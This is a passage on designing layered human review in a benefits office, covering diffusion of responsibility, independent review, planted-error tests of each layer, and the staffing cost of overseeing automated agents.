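A common objection to layered checks is that each reviewer becomes less careful because others are also checking, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The approver assumes that validation would have caught any mistake, and the validator assumes that the approver will look at the file.

Two reviewers can catch fewer errors than one if each checks less carefully because of the other. If two people independently catch 40% of errors each, together they catch 64%. If each catches only 20% because they know about the other, together they catch 36%, fewer than one careful reviewer would. Even 64% is optimistic, because an error that is hard for one person to spot is often hard for another.

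A later check doesn't guarantee honest work earlier, either. USDA reviewers re-examine part of the states' SNAP quality-control sample, but that did not stop state reviewers from learning to understate the errors they found.

The objection is strongest when reviewers do the same job with the same material, so an office can give them different jobs. Software and a validator can check whether the conclusion follows from the rules, while the approver checks whether the certificate is genuine and whether the grandmother can look after the child. The approver has less reason to leave the phone call to someone else if she knows nobody else will make it. Her screen should therefore list what validation did not check, since a green tick marked "validated" would encourage her to rely on the validation.

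When a decision is serious enough for two people to do the same job, the EDPS recommends that they review independently, that the office record how often they disagree, and that a formal procedure settle disagreements. If two officials almost never disagree about difficult cases, the office should check whether they are working independently.

The office also needs to test each layer separately. Errors planted before validation mostly test validation, because few of them reach the approvers. To test the approvers, the office can plant errors in cases that validation has already marked as "matching". If approvers catch 40% of errors in unmarked cases but only 15% of similar errors in marked ones, they are relying on the marks. The office can then hide the marks until approvers have recorded their own view of the facts.

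Each added layer of oversight takes staff time. The German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed said that staff outside digital units already had heavy workloads and saw new oversight duties as a burden. The researchers want operating departments to do much of the oversight of agents, but would keep some of it central because people who use an agent every day may be influenced by it. In a benefit office, the central team could run the planted-error tests and the audit, and a named manager could be responsible for each layer's results. If a layer catches almost nothing that the others miss and the law doesn't require it, the manager can drop it and spend the hours calling claimants.
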